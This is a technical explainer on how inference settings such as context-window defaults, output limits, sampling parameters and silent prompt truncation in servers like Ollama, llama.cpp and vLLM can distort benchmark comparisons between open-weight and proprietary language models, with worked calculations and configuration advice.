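# How inference settings distort benchmark comparisons between open and proprietary language models

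## What stands between a model's weights and its benchmark score

A language model benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. The GSM8K test set has 1,319 word problems in school arithmetic, and GPQA-Diamond has 198 multiple-choice science questions. The score is usually the percentage of right answers. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and independent groups run the same benchmarks to rank models.

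Published benchmark rankings include both open-weight and proprietary models. An *open-weight model*, often loosely called open-source, is one whose weights (the numbers learned in training) anyone can download and run. A *proprietary model* is available only through its developer's service or those of licensed partners. The rankings give each model one score per benchmark, which readers naturally treat as a property of its weights.

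A model's weights need software to run them, and that software has settings that can affect scores more than any difference between models. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) found that raising only the limit on answer length took one open-weight model from 0.08% to 93.18% on GSM8K. Whoever runs an open-weight model has to choose the settings or accept a server's defaults, whereas the developer of a proprietary model has already chosen most of them. When an open-weight model scores lower than a proprietary one, the cause could therefore be its weights or its settings.

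### One question, from the dataset to the score

A problem in the style of GSM8K might read, "A baker fills 12 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 70 rolls. How many are left?" The correct answer is 26.

A program called the *test harness* puts this question to the model. An evaluation in *Inspect*, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source harness, has a dataset of questions and target answers, a solver that gets an answer from the model, and a scorer that marks that answer. The harness takes the baker problem from the dataset and adds instructions, such as to work step by step and to put the answer on a last line that starts with "ANSWER".

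It then sends the text to a server as an API request, a structured message from one program to another. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* sets out the format that most other services imitate. The request names a model and contains a list of messages, each with a role that marks it as instructions from the application's developer, a message from the user, or an earlier reply from the assistant. The request can also include settings, and the server applies a default for any that are omitted. The server may be the evaluator's own machine or an *endpoint*, one provider's hosted copy of a model. A popular open-weight model has many endpoints, and these may behave differently.

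A language model continues a sequence of *tokens*, units of text that are often a short word or part of one. A *chat template* converts the messages, and the descriptions of any tools the model may use, into the exact token format used in the model's training. The template inserts control tokens that mark where each speaker's turn begins, and usually one more at the end to mark the start of the reply. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* compares two chat models built on Mistral-7B. One uses a pair of marks around each user message, and the other uses a label for every speaker. Hugging Face warns that such models perform drastically worse with the wrong control tokens. Without the mark that opens the reply, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

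The tokens now reach the *inference engine*, the software that runs the weights. Common engines include vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp and Ollama. The engine holds the weights in memory at some *precision*, the number of bits it uses to store each one. Using fewer bits saves memory but rounds the weights more coarsely. From the weights and the tokens so far, the engine computes a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process.

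The *sampling parameters* (temperature, top-p, top-k, min-p and repetition penalties) determine how each token is chosen. A higher temperature, for example, makes unlikely tokens more likely to appear. *Greedy decoding* always takes the most probable token, and evaluators usually request it by setting the temperature to 0. Because each token becomes input for the next, one different choice early in an answer can change the rest of it.

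Suppose the model writes that 12 times 8 is 96, that 96 minus 70 is 26, and ends with "ANSWER: 26". The harness then has to extract the answer from that text. One scorer in the tutorial for the UK AI Security Institute's harness searches for a line in the expected format and, if there is none, marks the response incorrect with the note "No answer". Other scorers take the last number in the text. Here both rules return 26, which matches the target, so the question is counted as correct.

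If generation had stopped right after "96", the pattern rule would find nothing and the last-number rule would return 96. Either way, the baker problem would count as wrong, and the final percentage would not show whether the cause was the cutoff or an arithmetic mistake.

### Prompt and answer share one window

Much of the trouble comes from confusing two quantities with similar names. The *maximum context length* is the most tokens a model is designed to handle at once. The *context window* is the number of tokens the server allots to a request, which may be far smaller. Documentation often uses "context length" for both. Ollama's *Context length*, for example, gives a default of 4k tokens on a machine with less than 24 GiB of graphics memory, but this is the context window. A model designed to handle sixty times as many tokens would still get 4k on that machine unless someone changed the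 setting.

The prompt and the output share the window. vLLM defines its window setting in just those terms, as "prompt and output" together. There is usually also an *output limit*, the most new tokens the server may generate for one answer; many APIs call it `max_tokens`, and Ollama calls it `num_predict`. The room for an answer is whichever of the two runs out first:

room for the answer = min(output limit, context window − prompt tokens)

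With a context window of 4,096 tokens and a prompt of 3,000, the answer can have at most 1,096 tokens, even if the output limit is set to 8,000.

Reasoning models need a lot of room in the context window because they write out long working before they answer. This working takes up space even when the user never sees it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* puts its length at a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem.

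*Truncation* is the loss of part of a prompt or answer because it hit a limit. A run's *truncation rate* is the share of its answers cut off this way.

### Why an answer stops

Most answers should stop because the model produces an end token, which its training placed at the end of finished replies. The harness of the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect_ai.model* records this as `stop`, and Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* calls it `end_turn`. OpenAI also returns `stop` when the output contains a stop sequence, a string at which the evaluator has asked generation to end. A badly chosen stop sequence can therefore cut an answer short without the label revealing it. A model also stops to call a tool, which the harness labels separately.

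An answer that reaches the output limit gets the label `max_tokens` from the harness and from Anthropic, and `length` from OpenAI.

The third possibility is that the window fills up before the answer reaches its output limit. The harness's label for this is `model_length`, and Anthropic's is `model_context_window_exceeded`. Not every service distinguishes the two limits. At Fireworks AI, which hosts open-weight models, `length` can mean either. Because the remedies differ, the evaluator then has to use the token counts, which the harness stores with each response, to tell which limit ended the answer. If the output is exactly as long as the output limit, that limit ended it, and if the prompt and output together add up to the window, the window did.

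Last, a request can fail to return a usable answer because the server is overloaded, the evaluator has exceeded a rate limit, or the connection times out. How this affects the score depends on the evaluator's convention. The default described in the UK AI Security Institute's *Handling Errors* is to halt the evaluation at the first such error. An evaluator can instead tell the harness to retry, to tolerate some failures and leave those questions unscored, or to score them on whatever the model had produced by then. In a test of hosting companies, the independent benchmarking group Epoch AI allowed up to three retries and then counted any remaining error as a wrong answer. For the scores it publishes on its benchmarking hub, it makes sure that no errors remain, except in pathological cases. Counting errors as wrong lowers a model's score when its server is unreliable, while leaving them out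 changes which questions the average covers. A refusal by the model is not a failed request, and the harness by default scores it like any other response.

All this belongs in the *run record*, the file that lists every setting and software version behind a score. The UK AI Security Institute's harness logs the raw request and response for the first few calls to each model and for every call that ends in an error. An evaluator can use these logs to check that the request included the intended temperature, but it is harder to tell whether the server applied it.

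### Who chooses each setting

*The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) classifies inference engines by how much control users have over the hardware and software. Users have the most control when they run the software themselves. Managed platforms, and routers that pass requests on to other providers, add components that are hidden or that only the provider controls. For comparing open-weight with proprietary models, the practical way to divide engines is by where the model runs.

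| Setting | Open-weight model, run locally | Open-weight model, third-party host | Proprietary API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | Evaluator, or the engine's default | Host | Developer |
| Output limit | Evaluator, within the window | Evaluator, up to the host's cap | Evaluator, up to the developer's cap |
| Sampling parameters | Evaluator, or defaults from the model's files or the engine | Evaluator, where the host supports the parameter | Evaluator on some models; developer on many reasoning models |
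| Chat template | Evaluator, normally by keeping the one that comes with the model | Host | Developer |
| Precision | Evaluator, by choice of weight files and launch options | Host | Developer |
| Inference engine | Evaluator | Host | Developer |

The local column has "evaluator" in every row, and that control is often an advantage. But if the evaluator leaves a setting unspecified, its value depends on the engine. vLLM derives the context window from the model's own configuration. By default it also applies the sampling values in a file that comes with the model, as vLLM's *OpenAI-Compatible Server* explains, and if that file contains an output limit, the limit applies to every request to the server. Ollama sets the context window according to the amount of graphics memory. So the same weights, run under the same harness with no settings specified, can have different context windows on a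 workstation and a laptop.

A host makes most of these decisions for the evaluator and may not disclose them. Evaluators therefore look for a *reference deployment*, a copy that runs the official weights with the developer's recommended settings, to check other copies against. Epoch AI suggests that when the developer of an open-weight model also hosts it, that service could be the reference, although evaluators with private test questions may not want to send them there.

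Evaluators have less to get wrong with a proprietary API, partly because they cannot change some of the settings. NVIDIA's guardrails library strips the temperature from requests to OpenAI's reasoning models, since most of them reject it. In 2025, Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI models, listed temperature, top-p and two repetition penalties as unsupported on the reasoning models of the time. OpenAI instead offers a reasoning effort setting, which guides how much the model thinks before answering and has levels that vary by model. An evaluator can still handicap a proprietary model by choosing a low effort or a short output limit, but there are fewer ways to do so by accident. The same lack of access prevents outsiders from giving the open and proprietary models the same temperature, or from checking the proprietary model's template and precision.

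### Systematic error and noise

One way a score can misrepresent a model's capability is through *systematic error*, in which a wrong setting shifts the score in one direction. For example, if the output limit is too short for the working that a problem needs, long answers get cut off in every run. Ten runs will then give similarly low scores, and averaging them won't correct the error, so agreement between runs doesn't show that the settings were right.

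*Noise* is the scatter between repeated runs with the same settings. Much of it comes from sampling: at any temperature above 0 the engine draws tokens at random, so a model may solve a problem on Monday and fail it on Tuesday. How much this moves the score depends on the number of questions. If a model had a chance *p* of answering each of *n* questions correctly, independently of the others, the standard deviation of its score from run to run would be

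√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

If a model has a 0.75 probability of answering each of GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions correctly, independently of the others, the standard deviation of its score between runs is about 3.1 percentage points. Real models get some questions right almost every time and others hardly ever, which makes the scatter smaller. Even so, a two-point gap between single runs of two models on a benchmark of this size is weak evidence that one of them is better. Averaging over more runs reduces this scatter but not the uncertainty that comes from having only 198 questions.

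Greedy decoding removes random sampling, but some variation can remain. Inference engines round their arithmetic, so the result can depend on the order of operations, which can change with the number of requests the server is processing together. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny numerical difference determines which one is chosen, and the answers differ from that point on.

Differences between engines can resemble both systematic error and noise. Pape and colleagues trace them to defaults that a user can correct and to numerical drift from the optimisations that make an engine fast. A wrong default is a systematic error. Drift is harder to classify. It looks like noise because it has no built-in tendency to help or hurt, but an engine that always rounds the same way may give the same altered answers in every run. Repeating the benchmark on that engine would not reveal the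 drift, though running the same weights on another engine might.

Noise affects open-weight and proprietary models alike, and more runs and more questions reduce it for both. To remove systematic error, evaluators have to find and correct the wrong setting. In the table above, most of the settings that an evaluator, or a third party acting on the evaluator's behalf, can get wrong apply to open-weight models.

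## What a small context window does to a benchmark run

To save memory, several local servers default to a context window far smaller than the model's maximum, which makes it easy to introduce a systematic error by running a benchmark with too small a window. According to Docker's *Configuration options*, each additional 1,000 tokens of window takes roughly 100 to 500 MB, depending on the size of the model. A small default lets a model start on an ordinary laptop and is enough for a short chat, but many benchmarks need a larger window for the prompt or the answer.

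### Default windows, and how they have changed

Ollama has changed its default context window twice. The default was 2,048 tokens until 2025, when version 0.6.7 doubled it to 4,096. In *ollama*, tidely recorded this change while updating a client program to match. Version 0.15.5, released in February 2026, replaced the single default with three tiers that depend on graphics memory. *chore(deps): update dependency ollama/ollama to v0.15.5* (2026) reproduces the release notes, which list 4,096 tokens for less than 24 GiB, 32,768 for 24 to 48 GiB, and 262,144 for 48 GiB or more.

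Ollama's own pages gave conflicting figures on 31 May 2026. Its page on context length listed the tiers, while its *FAQ* still gave 4,096 tokens without qualification. The release notes show that the tiers apply, so the FAQ is right only for machines in the lowest one. An older copy of the *FAQ* on another site still gives 2,048, as do many posts written in 2026. An evaluator who finds a window of 2,048 today probably has a very old installation or a client that sets that number. The prompt tool Fabric, for example, hardcoded 2,048 until January 2026, according to NewReleases' *github danielmiessler/Fabric v1.4.383*.

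Other servers have different defaults. In an August 2026 copy of Debian's manual page for llama.cpp, the default context size is 0, which means the engine takes the size from the model. Docker Model Runner sets the window to 4,096 tokens when it uses llama.cpp, so the engine's name alone is not enough to identify the window size. For LM Studio, a desktop program for running models, the only source is a remark in a 2024 forum thread started by the user lynx. It describes the default as much smaller than the model's maximum but gives no figure.

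| Server | Default context window | Version or date |
|---|---|---|
| Ollama | 2,048 tokens | Before 0.6.7 |
| Ollama | 4,096 tokens | 0.6.7 (2025) to 0.15.4 |
| Ollama | 4,096, 32,768 or 262,144 tokens, by graphics memory | From 0.15.5 (February 2026) |
| llama.cpp | Taken from the model | Manual page, August 2026 |
| Docker Model Runner with llama.cpp | 4,096 tokens, with exceptions for some models | Current documentation |
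| Docker Model Runner with vLLM | The model's maximum | Current documentation |
| vLLM | Taken from the model's configuration | Current documentation |
| LM Studio | Well below the model's maximum | User's remark, 2024 |

Ollama's tiers are especially likely to cause problems on shared hardware, where a scheduler may choose the graphics card. Stanford's *Ollama*, a guide for users of the university's Sherlock computing cluster, includes a job script that starts an Ollama server on any card from 16 to 80 GB but doesn't set a context window. The model gets 4,096 tokens if the scheduler assigns a 16 GB card and up to 262,144 if it assigns an 80 GB card. Two researchers could therefore submit the same script and publish different scores for the same weights. The tiers can also distort a comparison between open-weight models, because an evaluator who runs a small model on a small card and a large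 model on a large card also gives them different windows.

A client can request a context window of a particular size through Ollama's `num_ctx` parameter. *Ollama silently drops a history message larger than its context window* (Freeman, 2026) reports 51 runs under Ollama 0.33.3 and 0.34.0 in which the server always allocated the smaller of the window requested and the length at which the model was trained. Allocations were the same on computers with 16 GB and 64 GB of memory. When Freeman requested 35,851 tokens for a model trained at 8,192, the server allocated 8,192 without a warning.

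A request for a larger context window may also never reach the server. RAGFlow, a program that answers questions from a collection of documents, has its own maximum-token setting. A user can set it to 8,192 and Ollama will still run at 4,096, according to a reply from RAGFlow's automated assistant to joelam33-coder in *Ollama truncating input prompt context size*.

### When the prompt does not fit

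The simplest thing a server can do with an over-long prompt is reject it. Docker's *How to solve the context size issues with context packing* shows a server returning error 400 with a message that the request has 8,860 tokens and the window 8,192. The message makes the cause clear, and there is no answer for a scorer to mark as wrong. llama.cpp's server did not always reject such prompts. In 2024, prfd's *server : avoid breaking KV cache when prompt >= n_ctx* described it as truncating them by half before generating.

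Ollama shortens prompts that exceed the context window. In *Users not warned when input is longer than supported context*, giocomai reported the problem to the developers of mall, an R package that applies language models to columns of text. The report quotes a "truncating input prompt" line from Ollama's log, written when the default context window was still 2,048 tokens. The line lists limit 2048, prompt 8923, keep 5 and new 2048. Ollama kept the first 5 and the last 2,043 of the prompt's 8,923 tokens and deleted the 6,875 in between, which is 77% of the prompt.

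When a text exceeds the context window, tests show that Ollama keeps the end. Guides written by users disagree about this, and some say it keeps the beginning. giocomai sent a long text followed by a request for its first ten words, and the reply was wrong with a 2,048-token window and right with a 32k window. University of New Mexico's *The context window* (2026) reports that small windows gave right answers about the ending of a poem and wrong ones about its beginning, although the testers had expected to lose the end.

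The shortened prompt in the log line fills the entire window, so the server has to discard still more of the prompt to make room for an answer.

When a conversation exceeds the context window, Ollama can drop whole messages. According to a comment in an older version of its source code, it always keeps the latest message and the system messages, which contain the application's instructions, so it can drop only earlier turns.

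Freeman tested this with conversations that each had a system prompt, a long block of filler text as a user message, a one-word reply, and then a question. Freeman intended the filler to be 28,000 tokens long and requested a window of 35,851, which should have held everything. Of the eight models small enough for both computers, three processed about 29,500 prompt tokens, so the filler had reached them. The other five processed between 3,819 and 4,374, the length of the system prompt and question alone. Ollama had removed the filler entirely, although in most of these cases a large part of it would have fitted. Across fourteen models, including six larger ones, Ollama removed the filler for eight. None of the responses contained an error or a warning.

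Two of the five small models had been trained at 8,192 tokens, too few to hold the filler. The other three had windows of 32,768 or more, and for them the same text came to more than 28,000 tokens because models divide text into tokens differently. An evaluator can therefore give every model the same text and request the same window, and some of the models will still answer without the text.

Freeman's history was a single oversized message, so the runs do not show which messages Ollama removes from a long conversation of short ones. If a system prompt is too long for the window, Ollama instead cuts it short and keeps the rest.

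Ollama has been moving unevenly towards returning errors instead of silently truncating input. PulseAugur's *Ollama Releases v0.30.9 with Architecture Support and Bug Fixes*, an AI-written summary of a June 2026 release, mentions a new error check for messages that exceed the window. Freeman's runs in September used later versions and still lost messages silently, so the check cannot cover every case. On 9 November 2026, version 0.40.16 stopped silent truncation by default on `/v1/responses`, according to Releasebot's *Ollama Release Notes* (2026). Clients can also send requests to other addresses, which the note does not mention.

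### When the window fills during the answer

A prompt can fit and the window can still run out while the model is writing. One option then is *context shifting*: the engine throws away old tokens and carries on. An older version of llama.cpp's server code, visible in *server : remove self-extend features*, shows the arithmetic. The server protects a number of tokens at the start and, unless the request specifies otherwise, discards half of the rest:

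tokens discarded = (tokens in the window − protected tokens) / 2

By default, llama.cpp protects only the prompt's start-of-text marker, if the model uses one. Suppose the window is 4,096 tokens and the question takes up 1,096. After about 3,000 tokens of working, the window is full. The server keeps the marker and discards the next 2,047 tokens, which include all of the question and about the first 950 tokens of working. The model then continues from the remaining working without the question, and may confidently answer a slightly different question.

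With context shifting off, generation has to stop when the context window is full. In May 2025, *server : do not return error when running out of context* (ngxson, 2025) stopped the llama.cpp server from reporting this as an error. Ollama lets the client choose through two fields documented at pkg.go.dev. The `shift` field makes the server shift the history "instead of erroring", and the `truncate` field governs prompts that are too long from the outset.

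| Situation | What the server does | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Docker Model Runner, prompt too long | Returns error 400 | No answer to score |
| Ollama, one long prompt | Cuts it and continues | The first few tokens and the end |
| Ollama, long earlier messages | Removes them whole and continues | System messages and the latest message |
| llama.cpp, window full during the answer, shifting on | Discards half of the unprotected tokens and continues | Protected tokens at the start and the most recent text |
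| llama.cpp, window full during the answer, shifting off | Stops generating | The unfinished answer |

With vLLM, the context window mostly overflows when an evaluator has lowered the default to save memory, or when a benchmark task needs more context than the model supports.

### What the damage looks like in the answers

Truncation often removes the instructions first, because harnesses tend to put them at the start of the prompt. giocomai asked for keywords about electricity and got a summary of the text, and other requests also produced a summary. In a benchmark, the missing instruction may be the one that specifies the answer format. The model can then solve the problem and still get no credit because it didn't write the "ANSWER" line.

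Many benchmarks also place a few solved questions, called *few-shot examples*, before the real one. If the harness sends them in the same message as the question, cutting from the front removes the earliest examples. If it sends them as earlier turns of a conversation, Ollama may drop entire turns. In both cases the final question is intact and the model gives a sensible reply, but the evaluator reports a five-shot score for a model that saw two examples or none.

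Missing documents are harder to recognise because the model may make up their contents. The University of New Mexico test used Oscar Wilde's *The Ballad of Reading Gaol*, a six-part poem of about 5,215 tokens. The test ran the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open-weight model, through Ollama with its reasoning mode off. Each question went into a new chat, and only the size of the context window changed.

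The model had to summarise each of the poem's six parts in one sentence. With 8,192 tokens, it got all six right. With 4,096, it described real events from the poem but assigned them to the wrong parts, usually one part too early. With 2,048, only the end of the poem was in the window, and the model produced six plausible summaries that were mostly made up and quoted a line that Wilde never wrote. These are single answers from one model about one poem, so they do not measure how common such errors are. The poem is also famous, and the model had probably seen it in training, which would make convincing inventions easier. The 4,096-token result still matters because Ollama would now use that window by default on the test's RTX 4070, which has less than 24 GiB of memory.

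Agents, which work through a task by calling tools and reading the results, reach the limit gradually because every tool result stays in the conversation. If the instructions and tool descriptions take up 2,000 tokens and each call with its result adds 700, a 4,096-token window overflows on the third call. The record of earlier steps then starts to disappear, and the agent may reopen a file it has already read or reverse its own edit. If the tool descriptions are lost too, it may stop calling tools and write prose instead. Ollama recommends at least 64,000 tokens for agents, web search and coding tools, more than fifteen times its lowest default.

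A reasoning model may run out of context even when the prompt is fairly short. A 1,000-token question leaves about 3,100 tokens in a 4,096-token window, and the working on a hard problem may need far more. If generation stops partway through the working, there is no final answer, and many interfaces that separate the working from the answer will show an empty reply. Image models can also return no output. The Autodidacts' *How to increase Ollama context length* describes this happening with glm-ocr, an open-weight model that reads text from images, at Ollama's 4,096-token default.

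### Why it passes for a weak model

An answer to a shortened prompt usually ends normally, and the harness records `stop`. The truncation rate can therefore be zero even when half of the prompts lost their beginnings. The truncation is recorded in the server's log, so an evaluator who reads only the harness's output won't see it.

The pattern of errors is misleading as well. Short questions fit and long ones do not, so the model does well on the first and badly on the second, just as a model with poor long-context ability would. On a multiple-choice benchmark, guessing also hides how bad the failures are. Let *s* be the share of prompts that overflow, *p* the model's accuracy on complete prompts and *q* its accuracy on shortened ones. The expected score is then

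(1 − *s*)*p* + *sq*

Suppose a model would answer 70% of questions correctly, whatever their length. If 30% of prompts overflow the context window and the model can only guess among four options on those, its expected score is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.25, or 56.5%. A somewhat weaker model could plausibly get the same score with no overflow, so the score alone doesn't show that anything went wrong.

Some wrong answers come from a weak model, and a wider window will not fix them. The model got one of the New Mexico questions, about a scene in the middle of the poem's longest part, wrong at all four window sizes. At 8,192 and 16,384 tokens, with the whole poem in the window, it gave the same wrong answer word for word. It got a question about the poem's opening wrong at 2,048 tokens but right at 16,384. An evaluator can make the same comparison by changing only the window size. If an error disappears,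 the window caused it, and if it persists once everything fits, the model is the more likely cause.

Proprietary APIs usually reject a prompt that is too long for the context window. Apple's developer documentation for the language model in its operating systems describes one such error, *LanguageModelSession.GenerationError.exceededContextWindowSize(_:)*, which signals to the calling program that the session has reached its window limit. In a benchmark run, the error appears as a failed request that the evaluator can investigate.

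The advantage comes from how these services handle requests, and an open-weight model can have it too. Docker's server rejects long prompts for the open-weight models it runs. The University of Virginia's *Current Limitations*, a page about the models the university hosts for its researchers, warns of overflow errors when a request exceeds the maximum context length. It also warns that a response may stop mid-sentence when the token budget runs out, so a server that rejects long prompts can still cut responses short without an error. Even within Ollama, models hosted in the company's cloud get their maximum context length by default, while those on a user's own machine get the tiered defaults.

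An evaluator might run a benchmark with prompts of about 9,000 tokens on a proprietary model through its API and on an open-weight model on a laptop with Ollama's current defaults. The proprietary model normally has room for the entire prompt, and the evaluator sees an error if it doesn't. The open-weight model receives less than half of each prompt and answers anyway. A table of the two scores would make the whole difference appear to come from the weights.

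### Two cases from coding tools

In late 2024, lynx was using aider, a tool that lets a language model edit code, with a 7-billion-parameter version of the open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder. The model handled short prompts well but seemed to lose its system prompt once the total length passed about 2,000 tokens. lynx first described this as a weakness of most models. Someone replied in the forum thread and suggested checking the context size.

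The cause was the context window. aider's display showed a conversation of 16,836 tokens and a maximum window of 32,768, which apparently left plenty of room. The actual limit was Ollama's default of 2,048 tokens, about 12% of the conversation. lynx attributed this to aider sending only 2,048 tokens, but Ollama more likely discarded the rest, since the fix was to have aider request a 32,768-token window. By January 2025, aider was requesting a window of at least 8k tokens from Ollama and warning users whose conversations exceeded the window. lynx gave no before-and-after scores, so the case shows how the mistake happens and how convincing the wrong diagnosis can be, but not how much the mistake lowers a score.

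The second case has scores, but they show the effect of the edit format rather than the context window. In June 2026 the programmer Hexter published results for local models on small C# tasks, run through aider on a 16 GB graphics card. Los Techies' *The Config That Changed Everything* reports that changing the edit format, a single line of configuration, took Qwen3-Coder 30B from 0 to 100 points out of 100. Before the change, the model had to return a list of changes to a file. Afterward, it had to return the complete file. Of the six models Hexter tried in both formats, two passed either way, three failed either way, and only Qwen3-Coder went from failure to success.

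Hexter blames the context window for a different group of failures, in which models began to loop, contradict themselves or delete code they had just written. According to Hexter, Ollama's default of 2,048 tokens filled up within two or three turns, and raising the window to 32,768 or more made long sessions stable. Lost history would be expected to cause these symptoms, but Hexter does not report how many failures the larger window fixed, and the 2,048 figure was more than a year out of date. A current version of Ollama would have given that card 4,096 tokens, and a current version of aider would have requested more. Some of the models also had other problems. Three spent the entire five-minute time limit on reasoning before they wrote any code. To find out how much the window contributed, Hexter would have had to rerun the failed tasks, changing only `num_ctx`.

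## Choosing, setting and checking the context window

Before running a benchmark, an evaluator can calculate the context window it needs by measuring the longest prompt and adding room for the answer. The evaluator then works out how much memory that window takes, sets it, and checks that the server applied it, because servers often allocate a different window from the one requested.

### Measuring the prompts and adding room for the answer

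The evaluator first runs every prompt through the model's own *tokenizer*, the program that splits text into tokens, and finds the longest one. Estimates from word or character counts can be badly wrong. In the tests described above, Freeman sized the filler text by its character count and expected 28,000 tokens. Freeman reports in *A full context breaks three local models, each in a different way* (2026) that the whole prompt came to about 42,600 tokens in a window large enough to hold it. The system prompt and question made up about 4,000 of those, so the filler was more than a third longer than intended.

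The count has to include everything the model will read: the system prompt, few-shot examples, tool descriptions, and the control tokens from the chat template. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, the function `apply_chat_template` builds this full sequence, and the evaluator needs its length. The same question can have a different length for each model, so the evaluator has to repeat the count for each one. A later check uses the count for each question, so these counts are worth saving.

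The next step is to add the output limit:

context window ≥ longest prompt + output limit

Suppose the longest prompt in a maths benchmark has 1,200 tokens and the evaluator wants to allow answers of up to 12,000 tokens, including the working. The window must then hold at least 13,200 tokens, plus a small margin in case the server's template adds a few more. A 16,384-token window would be ample. A 4,096-token window would leave 2,896 tokens for the answer, less than a quarter of the intended allowance. Only the answers to easy problems would fit, so the model would seem unable to do hard maths.

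Published settings don't always leave enough room for both the prompt and the answer. *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?* (2026) tested how well models label descriptions of bioassays, laboratory tests of a substance's biological effects. Four open-weight models ran in Ollama with a window of 9,000 tokens and an output limit of 8,192. An answer that reached the limit would have left only 808 tokens for the prompt. Most answers were probably short because they were labels in a fixed format, but one of the models, GPT-OSS 20B, reasons before it answers, and that reasoning also takes up space in the window.

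For an agent, the evaluator also has to allow for the growth of the conversation:

context window ≥ starting prompt + (turns × growth per turn) + output limit

The growth per turn includes the tool call, its result, and any working that stays in the conversation. A few trial tasks will give an estimate, and a high one is best because a single long file can take up more space than several ordinary turns. The agent from the previous section has 2,000 tokens of instructions and adds 700 for each call and its result. To make 33 calls and still have 4,000 tokens for the last reply, it would need 29,100 tokens.

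Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues (2026), in *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, first ran the τ-Knowledge benchmark with Ollama's default context window of 4,096 tokens, and three models solved at most 1% of the tasks. In τ-Knowledge, an agent serves a bank's customers with the help of 698 documents, and a task can require up to 33 tool calls. The average task requires 18.6 documents. At the collection's average length, these documents alone take up about 5,200 tokens, more than the window can hold.

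A score near zero could easily have been mistaken for a real result, because τ-Knowledge is hard. The best result its creators published was 39.69%, even with the necessary documents in the prompt. Lim and colleagues corrected the problem by requesting 32,768 tokens with every call and checking the context window on the running server.

### How much memory the window takes

Most of the extra memory a larger window needs is for the *key-value cache* (KV cache). In each layer of a model, an operation called attention lets the newest token draw on earlier ones. The layer computes a key and a value for every token, each a list of numbers. It compares the newest token with all the earlier keys to find which tokens are relevant, then combines their values. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change as the answer grows, so the engine stores them in the cache instead of computing them again.

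A layer has several *key-value heads*, and each head has its own key and value for every token. The *head size* is how many numbers a key or a value contains. The memory for the whole cache, in bytes, is therefore

2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens

where the 2 accounts for the key and the value. Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 32 layers and 8 key-value heads with a head size of 128. At 16 bits, each number takes up 2 bytes. One token then needs 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB.

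| Context window | Cache at 16 bits | Cache at 8 bits (approximate) | Cache at 4 bits (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 tokens | 0.5 GiB | 0.25 GiB | 0.13 GiB |
| 16,384 tokens | 2 GiB | 1 GiB | 0.5 GiB |
| 32,768 tokens | 4 GiB | 2 GiB | 1 GiB |
| 131,072 tokens | 16 GiB | 8 GiB | 4 GiB |

At 131,072 tokens, the maximum context length of Llama 3.1 8B, a 16-bit cache needs about as much memory as the 16-bit weights. The layer and head counts are in a model's configuration file. The head count is easy to get wrong because Llama 3.1 8B has 32 attention heads that share 8 key-value heads. Using 32 instead of 8 in the formula would make the estimate four times too high.

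A measurement from a real server agrees well with the formula. In *What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent*, Bozoğlan, Gündoğdu and colleagues (2026) found that a 12-billion-parameter model with 7.1 GB of weights took up 51 GB at a window of 262,144 tokens. The extra 43.9 GB is about 167 kB per token. The model was probably Mistral Nemo, the only one of that size in their results table. Mistral Nemo has 40 layers and the same key-value heads as Llama 3.1 8B, so the formula gives it 164 kB per token.

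Harnesses often send several requests at once to save time. Each request needs its own cache, so memory use grows in proportion to the number of simultaneous requests. In Ollama's example, a 2K window with four parallel requests takes as much memory as an 8K window. In the maths example, four simultaneous requests to Llama 3.1 8B at 16,384 tokens each would need 8 GiB of cache.

The formula overestimates the cache size for many newer models because some of their layers do not use the whole conversation. A *sliding-window layer* uses only the most recent tokens, so the engine can discard its older keys and values. *You don't need long context* (2026) describes an open-weight model that has three layers with a 512-token sliding window for every layer with full attention. If Llama 3.1 8B had that pattern, only 8 of its 32 layers would need a full-length cache, and the total at 131,072 tokens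 would drop from 16 GiB to just over 4 GiB. This saving depends on the engine discarding the older entries. llama.cpp does so by default, but with the `--swa-full` option it keeps a full-size cache for every layer.

An evaluator can also save memory by *quantizing* the cache, which means storing its numbers with fewer bits. Ollama's documentation describes the loss of precision at 8 bits as very small and usually not noticeable in the answers. At 4 bits it is small to medium, and may be more noticeable with long contexts, where saving memory is most useful. The effect varies between models, and Ollama applies the setting to every model on the server, so a comparison could handicap one model more than another even though their recorded settings match. A 16-bit cache is safer for a benchmark if it fits. Otherwise, the evaluator can send fewer requests at once, which takes longer but doesn't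 change the arithmetic.

### Where to set the window

| Server | Where to set the window | Can a request change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ollama, its own API | `OLLAMA_CONTEXT_LENGTH`, or `num_ctx` in a Modelfile | Yes, with `num_ctx` |
| Ollama, OpenAI-compatible API | The same two places | No, according to Ollama |
| llama.cpp | `--ctx-size`, which parallel requests may divide | No |
| vLLM | `--max-model-len` | No |

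In Ollama, the environment variable `OLLAMA_CONTEXT_LENGTH` changes the default context window for the whole server. To set the window for one variant of a model, the evaluator adds a line such as `PARAMETER num_ctx 16384` to a Modelfile, the text file that defines the variant, and builds the variant with `ollama create`. Programs that use Ollama's own API can include `num_ctx` in each request. In an interactive session, `/set parameter num_ctx` sets the window until the session ends.

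The environment variable works only if it reaches the server. The Autodidacts set it in a terminal and restarted Ollama, then tried passing it to `ollama run`, but neither changed the context window. This was probably because Ollama was running as a background service, which does not read variables from a user's terminal, and `ollama run` only starts a client. On Linux, the variable has to go in the service's configuration, which `systemctl edit ollama.service` opens. On a Mac, Ollama recommends setting the variable with `launchctl setenv` and restarting the application. However, Lim and colleagues found that the variable had no effect when the Mac desktop application was running the server. The application has a slider for the context window in its settings.

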